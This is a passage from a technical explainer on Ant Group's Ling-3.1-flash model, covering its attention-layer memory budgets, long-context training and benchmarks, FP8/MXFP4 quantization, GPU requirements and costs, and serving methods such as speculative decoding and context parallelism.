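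If Ling-3.0-flash uses a record of 576 numbers, as DeepSeek's models do, and each number takes two bytes, an MLA layer needs 1,152 bytes per token. The 7 MLA layers would then need 8,064 bytes per token, or 8.1 GB for a million tokens. If all 42 layers were MLA, they would need 48.4 GB.

If each KDA layer has 32 heads, and each head stores 128 × 128 numbers at four bytes per number, one layer needs 2.1 MB of memory and all 35 need 73 MB. This total is the same after a million tokens as after a hundred.

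| Design with 42 layers | Grows with the text (at 1 million tokens) | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in every layer | 688 GB | none |
| MLA in every layer | 48.4 GB | none |
| 7 MLA layers and 35 KDA layers | 8.1 GB | 0.07 GB |

Most of the saving relative to ordinary attention comes from MLA, which shrinks the cache by a factor of 14. Replacing five-sixths of the MLA layers with KDA shrinks it by another factor of 6. For very short texts, KDA takes more memory than MLA because each KDA layer uses a fixed 2.1 MB, enough for about 1,800 MLA records.

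A measurement supports the assumed record size. On AMD's MI300X processors, a memory pool of 105.15 GiB had room for 52.38 texts of 262,144 tokens each, according to vLLM's page for Ling-3.0-flash. That is about 8,220 bytes per token, within 2 per cent of the estimate. The difference also includes the space used by the KDA memories.

Other hybrid models need more memory. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs, lists a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with full attention in 16 of its 64 layers. It uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and value, instead of compressed records. It stores 64 KiB per token, or about 66 GB for a million tokens. Ling-3.0-flash needs about an eighth of that memory, though it has more than four times as many parameters.

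KDA saves less computation than memory, because the remaining MLA layers still compare every token with all the earlier ones. For the last token of a million-token text, the 7 MLA layers of Ling-3.0-flash make 7 × 32 × 1 million = 224 million comparisons. With heads the size of DeepSeek's, each comparison takes roughly 320 multiplications, or about 72 billion in total. The model's 5.1 billion active parameters account for only about 5 billion multiplications. On these assumptions, the comparisons take more computation than the parameters once the text passes about 71,000 tokens. With 42 MLA layers, that would happen at about 12,000 tokens.

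So processing a million tokens still takes a lot of computation, even though the cache now fits, which is why Ant developed its method of splitting long inputs across processors. The fixed memory also makes it harder to reuse work on a passage that many requests share, because the memory has no separate record of each earlier point in the text. vLLM (2026) had to change its core software to support this reuse for Kimi K3.

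### Does Ling-3.1-flash have the same layers?

inclusionAI mentions "improvements in architecture" in its introduction to Ling-3.1-flash but doesn't list them there. They could be in the attention layers, the experts or somewhere else.

Hugging Face tags Ling-3.1-flash as "bailing_hybrid", the name Ant uses for its models with two kinds of attention, so the model is very unlikely to have gone back to full attention in every layer. But the tag doesn't show that the layers without full attention use KDA, because the page for an 8-bit version of Ling-2.6-flash has the same tag, and that model uses Lightning Attention. KDA is still the best guess, since Ant adopted it for the whole Ling 3.0 generation only months earlier and describes the new model as an upgrade.

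The ratio is harder to guess because Ant has changed it repeatedly, as the model cards for *Ling-2.6-flash-base* and the Ling 3.0 models show. It varies even within one generation, since vLLM lists a repeating pattern of three KDA layers and one MLA layer for Ling-3.0-tiny. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model with 320 billion parameters, also uses a ratio of roughly three to one, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. That model's 11 full-attention layers save further computation by comparing each token with only a selection of the earlier ones.

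| Model | Layers with fixed memory | Ratio to MLA layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-2.6-flash | Lightning Attention | 7 to 1 |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | KDA | 3 to 1 |
| Ling-3.0-flash | KDA | 5 to 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA | 34 to 11 |

Anyone who downloads Ling-3.1-flash can look up the answer, because the loading code needs a configuration file with the number and type of layers.

The ratio makes little difference to whether one long text fits in memory. DeepSeek kept the 576-number record when it went from a model with 236 billion parameters to one with 671 billion. If Ling-3.1-flash uses the same record, each of its MLA layers needs 1.15 GB per million tokens. A model with 60 layers, for example, would need 11.5 GB at five to one and 17.3 GB at three to one. Both figures are small next to the 292 GB that the weights take up in their most compact form. The ratio would matter more for speed, and for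 a server that handles many long texts at once.

### From 8,000 tokens to a million

A model with enough memory for a long text may still handle it badly if it was trained only on short ones. Training on long texts takes a lot of computation, and most documents are short, so developers usually start with short texts and move to longer ones in stages. Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash on texts of up to 8,000 tokens at first, then 32,000, then 256,000. The previous generation also reached 256,000 tokens, in an extra stage after the main training.

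Long inputs are difficult partly because of how the model represents positions. Most language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly and capture the order of neighbouring words, while others rotate very slowly and capture long distances. When tokens are much farther apart than in training, the slow pairs reach angles that the model wasn't trained on, and its matches become unreliable.

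YaRN, a method from 2023, extends the length of text the model can read. It makes the slow pairs turn even more slowly, so that a longer text covers the same angles as before, and leaves the fast pairs almost unchanged. It also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. YaRN needs little or sometimes no extra training, but the model has to tell distant positions apart by smaller differences in angle.

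In Ling-3.0-flash this affects only the 7 MLA layers, because KDA gets word order from the sequence of its updates. The Kimi team left position information out of its model's MLA layers entirely, so that model has none to stretch.

Published sources list different native windows for Ling-3.0-flash, meaning the length it can read before stretching. Ant's developer site lists 256,000 tokens, extendable to a million. SGLang's guide to the model lists 128,000 and uses YaRN with a factor of 2 to reach 256,000. Both could be right if Ant designed the position settings for 128,000 tokens, then stretched them to 256,000 for the last stage of training. In that case, a million tokens would be eight times the original range and four times the length of the longest training texts.

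Such numbers call for caution. Ant advertises a window of up to a million tokens for Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the version for images and video, but its recommended settings for running the model stop at 262,144. Some developers also start training on texts much shorter than the window they later offer. For one text-only model in Raschka's catalogue, with 280 billion parameters, the main training used texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its developer introduced the million-token window only in fine-tuning, a later and usually much shorter phase.

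It therefore matters most how much Ant trained Ling-3.1-flash on texts near a million tokens. Ant's October announcement, as 凤凰网科技 reported it, gives the size of the window but not the length of the training texts. The 256,000-token cap during the free trial could reflect the model's training, or Ant could have set it to limit the cost of a free service.

### Accepting a long text and using it well

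Long windows are now common among open models. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support*, a list of the models it could run from their release, mentions a million-token window for Ling-3.1-flash and at least eight others. The figure means that the software accepts a text of that length, not that the model uses it well. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found large differences in how well models use long texts.

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model a question about it. Many models do this almost perfectly, partly because the question and the sentence share words that attention can match. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Dresden, and the hidden sentence mentions only that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House. The model has to know that the opera house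 is in Dresden. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the test, answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens. Most of the others lost more than half of their short-text score at that length, though all accepted at least 128,000 tokens.

A longer input can make a model's answers worse even when the question stays the same. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025), including the leading ones of that summer, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In one experiment, the models answered questions about a history of conversations better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens.

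Newer models can make much better use of a window of the same size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) includes results from a test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several almost identical requests and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. With eight such requests in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released months earlier and also available with a million-token window, scored 18.5 per cent.

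A score like this at a million tokens would be the best evidence for Ling-3.1-flash. The four benchmarks that inclusionAI highlights cover office tasks, healthcare, software engineering and command-line tools. These benchmarks may involve long sessions, but they don't test recall separately. Ant's published speed tests are no substitute, because they measure delay rather than accuracy, and their inputs average only about 25,000 and 8,500 tokens.

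Ant ran several coding tests of Ling-3.0-flash with the full 256,000-token window, but it didn't treat a full window as the best way to run a long search. In BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the single-agent set-up summarised the session whenever it reached 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the window, then discarded the original and continued from the summary. Ant may have done this to save computation, or because the model searched better with a short, clean history.

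The same may be true for an organisation with, say, 700,000 tokens of contracts. Ling-3.1-flash can read them all at once, which helps if the question depends on many documents together, such as whether any two contracts conflict. If the answer is in one clause, it is cheaper to find the relevant contracts with an ordinary search and give the model only those, and *Context Rot* suggests the answer may well be better.

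## How much hardware does it take to run?

The smallest set-up Ant has reported for Ling-3.1-flash is a server with four data-centre GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation. (GPUs are processors first made for graphics, which now do most AI computing.) Ant very probably used GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, far more than any gaming card has. The model fits on four GPUs only because Ant compressed its weights to a little over half the size of the standard download. Without compression, Ant needed eight GPUs.

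The minimum hardware depends on memory, because a server has to keep every expert loaded even though each token uses only a few of them. At 16 bits per parameter, which many developers use for training, the model's 560 billion parameters take up 1,120 GB. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter less precisely, using fewer bits.

### From 16 bits to 8

Quantization replaces each weight $w$ with a short code $q$ and a scale $s$ that many weights share:

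$$w \approx s \times q$$

In FP8, the code has 8 bits. Ling-3.0-flash uses the E4M3 variant, which has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. It works like scientific notation with very few digits. The exponent gives the rough size of the number, and the fraction places it on one of eight steps between one power of two and the next. The largest number it can represent is 448, and the smallest above zero is about 0.002.

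Most weights are far smaller than 1, so the software picks a scale that puts the largest weight in a group near the top of this range. Ling-3.0-flash has one scale for each block of 128 × 128 weights, according to inclusionAI. If the scale takes 32 bits, it adds only 32/16,384 ≈ 0.002 bits per weight. Rounding changes a weight by at most about 6 per cent, except for very small weights at the bottom of the range.

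### From 8 bits to about 4

MXFP4 has only 4 bits per code: one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. They can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same numbers with a minus sign. Each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which has to be a power of two. The average is therefore

$$4 + \frac{8}{32} = 4.25 \text{ bits per weight.}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.09. A scale of 1/64 works because 0.09 × 64 = 5.76, just under the maximum of 6. The software multiplies every weight in the group by 64 and rounds each result to the nearest available code. To use a weight, it multiplies the code by 1/64.

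| Original weight | Times 64 | Nearest code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.0938 |
| 0.050 | 3.20 | 3 | 0.0469 |
| −0.020 | −1.28 | −1.5 | −0.0234 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The large weights stay fairly close to their original values, while the smallest one rounds to zero. Groups have to be small because the largest code in MXFP4 is only 12 times the smallest one above zero, so one unusually large weight can make most of its group round to zero. With 32 weights per group, it can affect at most 31 others. In FP8 the same ratio is more than 200,000, so thousands of weights can share a scale.

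Hugging Face user olka-fi converted the predecessor's routed experts to MXFP4 for *Ling-3.0-flash-MXFP4* and measured a relative error of about 11 per cent in the weights. The error was nearly the same in all 61,440 matrices, and olka-fi attributes it to the format itself rather than to a poor choice of scales. A model can work despite errors this large because they are close to random. Each number inside the model is a sum of thousands of products, so the errors partly cancel.

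### What Ant compressed, and by how much

Ant converted the routed experts of Ling-3.1-flash to MXFP4 and left the dense layers in block FP8. Local Model Watch's *医療特化MoEモデル「LingSante-3.1-flash-MXFP4」公開。SGLangで動作* (2026), an article on a Japanese site about downloadable models, describes the formats in more detail for the medical model LingSante-3.1-flash. In that model, the shared experts and attention matrices stay in FP8, the router weights and the input and output tables use 16 bits per number, and a few small sets of control values use 32.

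The parts that Ant kept at higher precision are small, and errors in them would do more harm. A slightly wrong score can make a router pick a different expert, which changes the result much more than a small error inside the right expert. olka-fi estimates that quantizing the shared expert would cause about half of the total loss in quality and save less than 1 per cent of the size. DeepSeek similarly stores the dense parts of a recent model in FP8 and the routed experts in 4 bits, according to SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1*.

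The sizes of LingSante's layers make it possible to check Ant's memory figures. The model has 72 layers, 4 with a dense feed-forward network and 68 with 512 routed experts each. A token's vector has 4,096 numbers and the vector inside an expert has 1,280, so the routed experts have

$$68 \times 512 \times 3 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}280 \approx 548 \text{ billion parameters.}$$

The extra layer for drafting tokens probably has 512 experts, as it does in Ling-3.0-flash. They would add 8 billion parameters, bringing the total across all experts to 556 billion. Reducing these from 8 bits each to 4.25 would save 243 GB (with 2³⁰ bytes to the gigabyte), almost exactly the drop from 534 GB to 292 GB that Ant reported. If the drafting layer's experts stayed at 8 bits, the saving would be only 239 GB, so Ant probably compressed those too.

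Ling-3.1-flash very likely has the same layout as the medical model, because further training normally leaves a model's layers unchanged and these sizes closely match Ant's figures for Ling-3.1-flash. If so, it uses 8 of 512 experts per token and has 63 KDA layers and 9 MLA layers. The ratio of KDA to MLA layers is then seven to one, up from five to one in Ling-3.0-flash.

### Which GPUs have enough memory

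Splitting the 292 GB of weights across four GPUs puts 73 GB on each. Hopper GPUs come with 80, 96 or 141 GB. The weights can't fill a GPU's memory, because the software also needs room for the record of each user's text and for intermediate results. vLLM's recommended settings for Ling-3.0-flash limit total use to 90 per cent of the memory, and the table applies the same limit to Ling-3.1-flash.

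| Hopper GPU | Memory | Usable at 90% | Left with FP8 weights on eight GPUs | Left with MXFP4 experts on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 80 GB | 72 GB | 5 GB | does not fit |
| H20 | 96 GB | 86 GB | 20 GB | 13 GB |
| H200, H20-3e | 141 GB | 127 GB | 60 GB | 54 GB |

Four 80 GB GPUs could hold the compressed weights and almost nothing else. Raising the limit above 90 per cent would free a few gigabytes at most, and less if Nvidia counts in decimal gigabytes. An organisation that already has eight H100s would do better to spread the compressed weights over all eight, which leaves about 35 GB on each. The FP8 version needs 134 GB per GPU when split over four, so it doesn't fit on four of any GPU in the table.

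In its October announcement, as reported by 凤凰网科技, Ant said only that the four GPUs were of the Hopper generation. Local Model Watch reports that the recommended set-up for the compressed LingSante-3.1-flash is four H20-3e GPUs. The H20-3e is a 141 GB version of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The instructions for Ling-3.0-flash also specify the H20-3e. Ant therefore very probably used it for the four-GPU test of Ling-3.1-flash too, so "four GPUs" shouldn't be taken to mean any four Hopper GPUs.

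The memory left over determines how much text the server can handle at once. If each of the 9 MLA layers stores 1,152 bytes per token, as seems to be the case in Ling-3.0-flash, a million tokens take 10.4 GB. Each text also needs a fixed 264 MB for the KDA memories, assuming the heads are the same size as in the older model. On an H20-3e, the remaining 54 GB would hold about five texts of a million tokens each, or many more short ones. The 96 GB H20 would have room for about 1.3 million tokens. The real limits are lower because intermediate results also use some of this memory.

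Adding GPUs increases this capacity less than one might expect. In the usual arrangement for four GPUs, each stores a quarter of the experts (128 per layer) and a quarter of the attention heads. But all the heads in an MLA layer read the same compressed records, so every GPU needs a complete copy of them. Ant's method for long inputs avoids these copies by dividing the text among the GPUs.

Ant's recommended command for the compressed medical model also limits the context to 262,144 tokens. There is enough memory for a million, so the limit must have another cause, such as speed or caution about quality. An organisation that needs the full window should test it before buying a four-GPU server. 杨 adds that the hardware a team needs depends on the length of its texts, the number of simultaneous requests and the settings.

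The reference set-up for the uncompressed medical model is eight H200s or four GB300s, according to Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026), an article on an automated French news site. The GB300, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has about 288 GB of memory per GPU, and the two set-ups have nearly the same total memory. By memory alone, two GB300s could hold the compressed version.

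### Four-bit storage on GPUs without 4-bit arithmetic

Blackwell GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but Hopper GPUs can't. On Hopper, the software has to expand each MXFP4 weight to 8 or 16 bits just before using it. Storing the weights in 4 bits still saves memory and the time it takes to move them to the arithmetic units, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

This tradeoff suits the H20, which *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as having a cost advantage and high memory bandwidth but comparatively little computing power. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares it with the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU with more memory and far more computing power, and concludes that the H20's strength is that companies can deploy it in large numbers.

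Expanding the weights quickly requires specialised code. Ant Group wrote some with the developers of vLLM and released it in October as Humming (vLLM, *Announcing Humming*, 2026). The four-GPU set-up for LingSante depends on Humming. The operator can choose 8 or 16 bits per number for the vectors that enter the experts. Eight bits allow faster arithmetic on Hopper GPUs but cause a little more rounding.

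### What compression costs in accuracy

Ant compared versions of Ling-3.0-flash on four tests: GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), IFBench (following exact instructions), SciCode (scientific programming) and ArcPrize (abstract puzzles). The FP4 version, like the compressed Ling-3.1-flash, uses 4 bits only for the routed experts. INT4 is another 4-bit format, whose codes are evenly spaced whole numbers.

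| Test of Ling-3.0-flash | 16-bit | FP8 | INT4 | FP4 | FP4 against FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 84.97 | 84.00 | 83.65 | 82.42 | −1.58 |
| IFBench | 74.49 | 73.40 | 72.20 | 72.33 | −1.07 |
| SciCode | 41.24 | 40.37 | 39.35 | 39.79 | −0.58 |
| ArcPrize | 68.75 | 67.18 | 67.56 | 64.16 | −3.02 |

The FP4 version lost 2.7 points on average against the 16-bit original, and 4.6 on ArcPrize. Some of this is chance. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, so the 2.55-point drop there is about five questions, and INT4 scored slightly higher than FP8 on ArcPrize. But all twelve quantized scores are below the corresponding 16-bit scores, which is very unlikely to be chance.

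Ling-3.1-flash comes in FP8. Going from FP8 to MXFP4 lost the older model an average of 1.6 points. Larger models often tolerate quantization better, so the loss could be smaller for Ling-3.1-flash. Ant used the simplest method for the medical version, rounding each weight to the nearest code without using sample texts to correct for the errors or training the model further. Other developers prepare for 4 bits earlier. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained the experts of its MiniMax-M3.1-Flash with quantization in mind, so that the weights could adapt to the rounding.

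inclusionAI's model card for Ling-3.1-flash has no comparable table. The card for the compressed LingSante shows scores, but Ant measured them on the uncompressed model. That card warns that quantization may change how the model reasons, which tools it chooses and when it stops, and advises users to test the compressed version in their own set-up. Such changes matter most in long agent tasks, where choosing the wrong tool at one step can spoil all the later ones.

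Software bugs can reduce a compressed model's quality more than rounding does. Ling-3.0-flash limits the size of certain values inside its experts in the last seven layers. While preparing the MXFP4 version, olka-fi found that vLLM's code for this format did not apply the limit. In one example, an expert produced 20 instead of about 7.8. The model would still have run, but its text would have been worse. olka-fi published a correction along with the weights. Anyone who installs a compressed Ling model should compare some of its answers with those of the online service before relying on it.

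### What a server costs

In 2025, many cloud companies charged roughly 2 to 4 dollars an hour to rent one H200, though prices vary a lot with the provider and the length of the contract, and may have changed since. At 3 dollars each, four GPUs cost 12 dollars an hour, or about 105,000 dollars for a year of continuous use. The eight GPUs for the FP8 version cost twice that. Buying an H200 cost very roughly 30,000 to 40,000 dollars in 2025, so four would cost 120,000 to 160,000 dollars, plus the rest of the server, electricity and staff.

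Running the model in-house is unlikely to be cheaper than using the online service. At the price Artificial Analysis calculated, 19 US cents per million tokens, 105,000 dollars buys about 550 billion tokens, or 1.5 billion a day for a year. In Ant's own load test, a four-GPU server processed input and output tokens at a combined rate of about 1.1 billion a day. Few organisations could keep a server that busy day and night, so the main reasons to run the model in-house are privacy and control.

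### Who can run it

A company or university with one modern eight-GPU server can run Ling-3.1-flash, and a small team can rent the hardware by the hour. Almost no personal computer can run it. The earlier Ling-3.0-flash is much easier to run. olka-fi's version of it takes 77.6 GB and fits on one large GPU, and vLLM lists Ant's own 4-bit versions as working on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

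Stronger compression could reduce the memory Ling-3.1-flash needs. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, offers the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax-M3.1-Flash at about 2 bits per weight. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* lists this version at 143.9 GB with a "top-1 accuracy" of 91.5 per cent, which is how often its most likely next token matches the original model's. The 4-bit version takes 249.4 GB and reaches 98.0 per cent. With the same compression as the 2-bit version, Ling-3.1-flash would need about 190 GB, which would fit in a workstation with 256 GB of ordinary memory. It would run slowly there, and at the same accuracy its most likely next token would differ from the original's about once in every twelve.

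The usual desktop programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, need the weights in the GGUF file format. As of late November, Local Model Watch had found no GGUF version of the compressed medical model. It noted that llama.cpp, which many of these tools depend on, already recognises the architecture, so someone could make a GGUF version.

Support for Chinese processors is uncertain, though it would matter to many of Ant's potential users. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in China has fallen to 34 per cent and Huawei's has reached 28 per cent, according to a TechNode headline from October. vLLM's list of tested hardware for Ling-3.0-flash includes Nvidia and AMD processors but no Chinese ones, and the set-ups for LingSante-3.1-flash use only Nvidia's. LMSYS reported in April that SGLang can run DeepSeek-V4 on NPUs, a class of AI processor that includes Huawei's Ascend chips. That support doesn't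 automatically extend to Ling, because Ling's KDA layers and mixed number formats need their own code on each type of chip. An organisation with only Huawei hardware would have to get a working version from Ant or Huawei, or write that code itself.

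## How fast does it run on an organisation's own servers?

In Ant's tests, a server with eight Hopper GPUs began answering after 0.6 seconds on average and then generated about 300 tokens per second. A server with four GPUs, which is enough for the compressed weights, completed 1.36 requests per second with answers of about 800 tokens each. Both results depend heavily on the kind of requests Ant sent, and some organisations can expect much longer waits.

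### Reading the input and writing the output

A server handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the input. All of the input is available from the start, so the GPUs can process thousands of tokens together, and the speed depends mostly on how much arithmetic they can do. In the second, called decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the GPUs must fetch the active parameters from memory again, and they do very little arithmetic with each parameter.

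Nvidia's H200 can do about 400 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An FP8 parameter occupies one byte, and generating a token takes only two operations for each parameter read. If the server generates one answer at a time, more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Most methods for speeding up decoding are designed to produce more tokens from each memory read.

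Users notice the two stages as two delays. The first is the time to first token, which includes prefill and any wait in a queue. The second is the interval between tokens, which determines how fast the rest of the response appears.

inclusionAI gives instructions for two free programs that manage this work, SGLang and vLLM. They process many users' requests as one batch and update the batch after every step, so a new request can start as soon as another finishes. They also divide the model among the GPUs and select which stored text to keep in memory. The SGLang project dates its support for Ling-3.1-flash to 14 October, the day before Ant published the weights.

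### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the spare arithmetic capacity to check several guessed tokens at once. One round works like this:

1. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens.
2. The main model processes all of them in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right. It accepts a token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ is the main model's probability for that token and $q$ is the draft model's.
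4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, using the main model's probabilities with a correction for what the draft has already covered. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the main model.

Each round therefore produces at least one token, and the rule in step 3 leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the draft model gives "yes" and "no" 50 per cent each, while the main model gives them 30 and 70 per cent. The software accepts every drafted "no", but accepts a drafted "yes" in only 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of cases, so "yes" appears 30 per cent of the time. In another 20 per cent of all cases, the software rejects a drafted "yes" and writes "no" instead, which raises "no" from 50 to 70 per cent. Speculative decoding can make the model faster or slower, but in principle it doesn't make the answers worse.

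Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, write the average time per token as

$$L = \frac{T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{verify}}}{\tau}$$

where $T_{\text{draft}}$ and $T_{\text{verify}}$ are the times for drafting and checking, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens gained per round. Longer drafts raise all three. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026), which SGLang developers wrote with Ant's engineers, has measurements of this for Ling-3.0-flash on four Blackwell GPUs with one user. The draft came from the model's built-in drafting layer, a method called multi-token prediction (MTP).

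| Tokens checked per round | Tokens gained | Time per round | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | 4.70 ms | 1.51 ms |
| 5 | 3.37 | 4.89 ms | 1.45 ms |
| 6 | 3.45 | 5.35 ms | 1.55 ms |

Going from five tokens to six gained almost nothing and made each round 9 per cent longer. LMSYS says the extra checking adds almost no time because the server reads the same weights for four tokens as for six. That can't be quite right for a mixture of experts, since more tokens usually need more experts.

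If the software rejects a drafted token, it can ignore the token's record in a Ling model's MLA layers, but the KDA layers have already mixed the token into their memory. SGLang therefore saves a copy of the KDA memory after each drafted token and keeps the one from the last accepted token. Ling-3.1-flash probably has about 264 MB of KDA memory per request, so copies for six tokens would take 1.6 GB. For Kimi K3, which also uses KDA, LMSYS instead stores the inputs to the memory and replays them, which takes about 1/32 of the space.

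### DSpark

Ant used DSpark, a newer form of speculative decoding, for Ling-3.1-flash. Researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek developed DSpark, and DeepSeek uses it in its own models. It changes how the draft model generates text and how much of that text the main model checks.

A draft model that writes one token at a time gets slower as the draft gets longer. One that guesses all positions at once is fast, but its guesses may not fit together. If both "of course" and "no problem" would suit the context, it may produce "of problem". DSpark guesses all positions at once and then corrects them from left to right with a small component called a Markov head. The probability of token $v$ at position $k$ becomes

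$$p_k(v) \propto \exp\big(U_k(v) + B(x_{k-1}, v)\big)$$

where $U_k(v)$ is the score from the parallel guess and $B(x_{k-1}, v)$ is a learned adjustment that depends on the token just before. After "of", it raises the score of "course" and lowers that of "problem". With the vocabulary of Ling-3.0-flash, a full table of adjustments for every pair of tokens would have almost 25 billion entries. DSpark approximates the table as the product of two thin matrices, which by default would need only about 80 million numbers.

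A second component, the confidence head, estimates how likely the software is to accept each drafted token if it has accepted all the tokens before it. Suppose these chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying them in sequence gives the chance that the draft survives to each position: 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.14. Checking the fourth token therefore adds only 0.14 tokens on average. That is still worthwhile on a quiet server, but on a busy one the same capacity could go to another user's first drafted token, which is much more likely to be accepted. DSpark ranks all users' drafted tokens by their chance of survival and adds them to the batch until the expected tokens per second stop rising.

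Cheng and colleagues tested DSpark on DeepSeek's live traffic. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated text 60 to 85 per cent faster for each user, at the same total output, than with a system that drafted only one token. The gain over longer MTP drafts can be much smaller. On a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters, LMSYS measured 378 tokens per second with DSpark and 346 with MTP, a difference of 9 per cent. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) also found DSpark faster than three-token MTP, on six mathematics and coding tests with a 285-billion-parameter model.

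DSpark's speed gain depends heavily on how predictable the text is, because the time spent drafting tokens is lost if most of the guesses are wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with a small Qwen model, DSpark gained 5.6 tokens per round on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on chat. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) reports that, on a server with mixed requests, the scheduler checked 5.2 tokens per round for school mathematics and 2.9 for poetry.

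In an LMSYS test with DSpark, Ling-3.0-flash wrote 1,120 tokens per second for a single user and gained almost 10 tokens per round. Ordinary users can't expect the same results, because LMSYS used random text as input and a draft model that writes up to 16 tokens at a time, while the published draft model writes 8.

DSpark also needs its own training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek trains an MTP layer together with the main model, but adds DSpark afterwards and at first leaves the main model unchanged. For Ling-3.0-flash, Ant published the DSpark draft model as a separate download. An organisation that runs Ling-3.1-flash with only a built-in drafting layer will probably generate text more slowly than Ant did.

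### Fewer, larger operations

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. Each takes time to start, and many write a result to memory that the next one has to read back. LMSYS found that in one 5.3-millisecond round on Ling-3.0-flash, the large matrix multiplications took only about 2.1 milliseconds, while small operations took 1.1 and exchanging results between the four GPUs took almost 1.

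Fusing operations means combining several into one kernel. In an expert, for example, the server can apply the curved function and the number-by-number product as part of the first matrix multiplication, before writing anything to memory. Ant mentions such fusions for Ling-3.1-flash but doesn't say how much they speed it up. One fusion made the Qwen model more than 10 per cent faster overall, and vLLM (2026) used another to cut the median time to first token of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash by about 19 per cent.

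### Reusing text from earlier requests

Many requests begin with text the server has already processed. An agent resends its whole history at every step, and a company's assistant may start every conversation with the same ten pages of instructions. With prefix caching, the server keeps the attention records for that text and processes only the new part.

The match has to be exact and start at the first token, because every record depends on all the text before it. If a program puts the current time at the top of each request, the server can't reuse anything that follows. Moving the time to the end lets the server reuse the matching text before it.

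GPU memory fills up quickly, so servers often move older records to slower storage. For Ling-3.0-flash, SGLang can write them to a shared store called Mooncake. Ant reports that this cut the time to first token for long inputs by 60 to over 80 per cent.

### Splitting a long input across GPUs

For long texts that the server hasn't seen before, Ant offers prefill context parallelism (PCP) and decode context parallelism (DCP). Both divide the text among the GPUs.

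PCP speeds up reading by splitting the text among GPUs. Tokens near the end have far more earlier tokens to compare with than those near the start, so if four GPUs each took a consecutive quarter, the last would have the most work. A common solution is to cut the text into eight pieces and give the first GPU pieces 1 and 8, the second 2 and 7, and so on, so that each has about the same amount of work.

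KDA layers need another method, because they update their memory token by token. Each update multiplies the memory by a matrix and then adds another matrix, so the updates for a whole piece of text combine into a single step of the same form:

$$S_{\text{end}} = A\,S_{\text{start}} + B$$

The GPUs can compute $A$ and $B$ for their pieces at the same time and then link the pieces. LMSYS has a parallel version of this stage for the Qwen model, whose linear attention is closely related to KDA.

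DCP helps with writing. Each GPU stores the MLA records of only part of the text and computes attention over that part. If GPU $g$ gets the result $o_g$ from records with a total weight of $Z_g$, the full result is

$$o = \frac{\sum_g Z_g\, o_g}{\sum_g Z_g}$$

The combined result is exactly what one GPU with all the records would compute. With the records split across GPUs instead of copied in full to each one, a server of four H20-3e GPUs would have room for about 20 texts of a million tokens instead of about five. But the GPUs have to exchange partial results for every token, so DCP helps little with short texts. In vLLM's tests on MiniMax-M3.1-Flash with 512,000 tokens of context, DCP made one part of the attention calculation, not the whole model, up to 3.3 times as fast.

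### Ant's latency test

Ant measured the delays for a single request on eight Hopper GPUs, using simulated production traffic. The average input was about 25,470 tokens, of which 76 per cent came from the cache, and the average answer was 224 tokens. The first token took 604 milliseconds on average, and later tokens followed every 3.28 milliseconds, 凤凰网科技 reported. An average request therefore took

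$$0.604 + 223 \times 0.00328 \approx 1.3 \text{ seconds.}$$

An interval of 3.28 milliseconds between tokens works out to about 305 tokens, or more than 200 English words, per second. That is far faster than anyone reads, but the speed is useful for agents, which have to finish one step before starting the next. Fifty steps like these would take a little over a minute, plus the time the agent's tools take to run.

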